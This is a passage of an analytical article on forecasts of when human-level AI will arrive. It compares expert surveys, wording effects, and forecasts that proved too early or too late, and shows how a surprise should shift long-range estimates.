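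| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI | – | 2061 | – |
| | | FAOL | – | 2136 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| | | FAOL | – | 2164 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| | | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | – |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Over 1,000 researchers | Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | – | About 2054 | – |
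| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |

The four groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave surprisingly similar dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees, who wanted the field to return to general intelligence, and 2048 among attendees of the philosophy conference, where Hubert Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker. It was 2050 for both the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors.

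Respondents could also tick "never" instead of choosing a year. For the 90% question, 16.5% did so. They may still have thought the machine possible, but would never be 90% sure of it. Just 4% ticked "never" for the 50% question, so about 96% gave the machine at least an even chance of arriving eventually, although they could choose years as late as 5000. Opinion had been quite different at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 voters chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than working in most professions, and the voters were a different group, so the results need not mean that anyone changed their mind.

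Some experts now avoid giving a date for human-level AI. Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field. The 12 members in 2026 included Toby Walsh, who in 2020 had estimated that human-level AI was at least half a century away. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions, none of which includes such a date. The panel thinks few people predicted even five years ago where AI would be today, and that the next five years will be just as surprising if the pace continues, but it isn't sure that it will. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models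 and more time spent reasoning.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are nearly the same event, yet the median forecasts for them were 75 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Besides the possibility that respondents took FAOL to require adoption, Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question included the condition that science continues undisrupted. People who answered about FAOL may therefore have allowed for wars and collapses, though this can hardly explain a gap this large. Counting from 2023, the forecasts put HLMI 24 years away and FAOL 93. If disruptions only paused research, the pauses would have to take up 69 of those 93 years. If a disaster ended research for good, and the disaster and HLMI each had a constant yearly chance, the disaster's chance would have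 to be nearly 3% a year, about the same as HLMI's.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. When the HLMI question mentions "every task", they may picture ordinary tasks, although HLMI also depends on the hardest one. AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

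The occupations that respondents named don't fit well with another possible explanation, that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Grace and colleagues reported in the preprint that the AI researchers most often expected the last jobs to be automated to be ones like their own, in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

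It isn't clear which date is better to quote. A respondent who had noticed that HLMI nearly implies FAOL would have had to move at least one of the dates by decades, and nobody knows which one they would have moved.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied how it asked for dates. It gave half the respondents, chosen at random, three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. It gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely HLMI was within each. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. People who are sure of their opinions should give the same forecast either way.

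One possible reason is that people who are unsure of an answer prefer moderate numbers. They may say 20 years when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, because that is neither imminent nor remote. If they are asked for the chance within 20 years, they may say 30%, because that is neither high nor negligible. Grace and colleagues don't know which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

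The wording has a larger effect than the 13-year drop in the HLMI median between 2022 and 2023. The drop still seems real, because AI Impacts used both versions in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 result of 37 years. Comparisons between different surveys are less reliable. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the method that yields earlier dates, and their median was 2040. The people AI Impacts asked in the same way in 2023 also gave 2040, but for a much harder milestone.

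Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that turning thousands of answers into one curve requires judgment, both in fitting each person's curve and in combining the curves. Suppose three people each expect a constant yearly chance of success, with median waits of 10, 20 and 200 years. The median of these waits is 20 years and the mean is 77. Averaging the three curves, as AI Impacts does, gives a combined chance that passes 50% after about 26 years. The median and mean also differ in Müller and Bostrom's results. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few respondents chose very distant years and nobody could choose one in the past.

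In the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Researchers may underestimate how much they disagree. Only 10% thought their view of HLMI's timing differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's, although the answers varied very widely.

Forecasts that don't come from surveys of researchers vary even more. Grace and colleagues cite a review of formal models whose median years range from 2052, for a model based on the computation done by brains, to after 3000, for a model based on counting insights. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power fall in the 2030s.

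### What the panel's 2050 means

LEAP's median year of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's opinion, we can remove the assumption by multiplying each percentage by 0.8.

| By the end of | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
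| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2058 | About 63% | About 51% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The year 2058 comes from drawing a straight line between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, both of which depend on the assumption. A 50% chance without the assumption requires a 62.5% chance with it, which the line reaches at its midpoint, in the middle of 2058. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median makes the panel sound about eight years more optimistic than it was.

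These figures also imply a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% from then until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2% for the rest of the century. Because the rate is fairly steady, this imaginary median expert evidently doesn't expect the pattern that limits on spending and electricity would suggest, in which AGI arrives either by about 2030 or much later. The steadiness may partly come from combining experts who disagree. If some expect AGI in 2030 and others in 2080, their combined forecast can look like that of one person who finds every year about equally likely.

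The question is about when the panel agrees that AI meets the definition, which could be years after AI first does. The definition requires a system that customers can buy, so a model that a company used only internally would not count. Someone would also have to test the system in every mainly non-physical occupation, or in enough of them to convince half the panel. Members could instead agree too early, after a run of impressive results in a few fields, but most of these complications would delay agreement.

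Experts were more optimistic in their answers to a different LEAP question. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would write prizewinning novels, finish years of research in days or weeks, outdo any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. This is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages usually exceed medians for small probabilities, which may explain some of the difference. One reader also argued that the organisers had significantly misreported the answers to this question.

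### Dates that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

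Other researchers of the time were more cautious. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. Müller and Bostrom's reading of his graph is that nobody said five years, 1% said ten, 17% said 20, 19% said 50 and 25% said more than 50. The 20-year forecasts had proved wrong by 1992 and the 50-year forecasts by 2022, so only those who said more than 50 years can still be right. No other poll of experts on human-level AI is old enough to check this way.

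For a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Müller and Bostrom, citing later work by Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague, warn that forecasts cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made.

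The surveys since then don't follow this rule closely. The median wait was about 27 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 45 in AI Impacts' survey of 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022 the median HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2060, so respondents were not simply adding a fixed number of years to the current date. But the 2023 survey's 24 years would fit in with the forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, which is a reason to be wary of it.

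Researchers had also misjudged how the field would advance. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to their milestone, allowing multiple answers. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40% and large datasets 36%. Yet neural networks and large datasets, together with faster computers, produced almost all the advances that have since made forecasters change their dates. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches respondents favoured and the years they gave, which suggests that few had derived their dates from a particular plan for building the machine.

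Some recent forecasts also expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. The prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor basis for estimating a success rate.

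### Dates that came too late

Most forecasts about particular tests have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that whatever they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months.

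| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030 | Todd, in or after August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030 | Median LEAP expert | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
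| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the experts' five-year forecast for programming almost immediately.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or by about 2050. The next year, after much more progress, the median forecast was four years later. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such a result, and Gary Marcus called his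 forecast "pure fantasy".

The respondents were wrong about the order of events as well as the dates. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top journal, and to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before that. They had probably assumed that whatever is hardest for people will be hardest for machines. But a program can check a proof, so AI can practise mathematics on a scale that is impossible for a novelist.

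Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster one continued. He also misread the scale of test scores. Progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025 and found that his forecasts became more accurate.

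Some forecasters predicted recent progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran for people who wanted to forecast the coming year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecast as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. The median forecaster in that survey expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. The group's accuracy on benchmarks gives that date some support, but they could still be wrong about how much the benchmarks leave out.

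Judging by a later survey, however, researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about most individual tasks. AI Impacts asked about 18 of the same tasks in 2016 and 2023. Researchers gave later dates in 2023 for 15 of them, even though the median HLMI forecast was 14 years earlier than in 2016.

The failed predictions in AI Forecast Ledger and the underestimates in Todd's table are largely compatible because they mostly concern different things. Forecasters have lately underestimated progress on tests with checkable answers. The prominent predictions that failed were mostly about whole jobs, such as a radiologist's, or about a workplace. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. HLMI is about ability, like the tests, but it covers everything a job involves, including the parts nobody has turned into a test, so forecasts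 of its date could be too early or too late.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Surveys of large groups can hide how individuals change their forecasts, because the respondents differ from one survey to the next. In 2023 and 2024, most of the well-known forecasters who have given dates for AGI or something close to it more than once moved their dates earlier. During 2025 many moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, though Todd moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who changed their date moved it earlier. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for AI that can replace a leading project's coding staff was mid-2032. In August 2026, it was January 2030.

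A record of forecasts moving earlier, then later, then earlier again is roughly what one would expect from people who react to real surprises, and isn't a sign of carelessness. A forecaster who can tell in advance which way the next change will go should make it immediately. If you give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and think next year's news is equally likely to raise that to 40% or lower it to 20%, your forecast is consistent. If you are sure the news will raise it, 30% is already too low.

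But a median date that moves two and a half years in eight months can't be reliable to within a year. The forecasters also read one another's work and look at the same few measurements, so ten of them changing their dates together is much weaker evidence than ten independent changes would be.

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel changed their forecasts less. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across all participants, 15% raised their rating by more than one point, while 11% lowered it by that much.

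### From a missed test to a forecast for 2060

Recent forecasting errors don't show how much to correct the long-range forecasts. In 2023, surveyed researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous problem in mathematics, and it solved one in about three, a ninth of the time. The same survey put HLMI 24 years away. Dividing that by nine gives less than three years, which would have meant HLMI by the middle of 2026, but no machine could do every task then and none can now. The error about mathematics was specific to mathematics and similar work, and nobody knows the right correction for repairing boilers or managing a company.

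Counting each missed forecast separately also overstates the evidence. FrontierMath scores, programming test scores and AI companies' revenue all rose faster than expected largely because the same models improved faster than expected. A forecaster who underestimated all three made closer to one mistake than three.

Even so, a surprise of this size should change forecasts for later decades. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views. On the optimistic view, present methods are enough, and HLMI has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does. On the pessimistic view, something important is missing, and the yearly chance is 0.5%. If the forecaster then sees a year of rapid progress and considers it three times as likely on the optimistic view as on the pessimistic one, the weight of the optimistic view should rise from 50% to 75%.

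| Chance of HLMI | Before the surprise | After the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 23% | 31% |
| Within 50 years | 57% | 75% |
| Within 300 years | 89% | 94% |

In this example, the forecast for the next 50 years changes most. HLMI is not likely within ten years even on the optimistic view, and it will probably arrive within 300 years on either view. This result depends on the factor of three. Someone who thinks test scores would have risen just as quickly with an important ability still missing should use a factor of one, which leaves these numbers unchanged. That position is defensible for robot hands but much harder to defend for mathematics or programming, because the people who expected something to be missing there named abilities that AI later acquired.

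Nobody can yet say how accurate the surveys are about human-level AI, because none of the years by which respondents gave it a 50% chance has arrived. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance that a machine able to do most professions would exist by 2022. No such machine appeared by then, which is the result a good 10% forecast would have nine times in ten. The respondents' near-certainty that such a machine will come eventually is even harder to check. Recent errors also affect that opinion least, because it would still be right if the machine arrived 20 years early or 40 years late.
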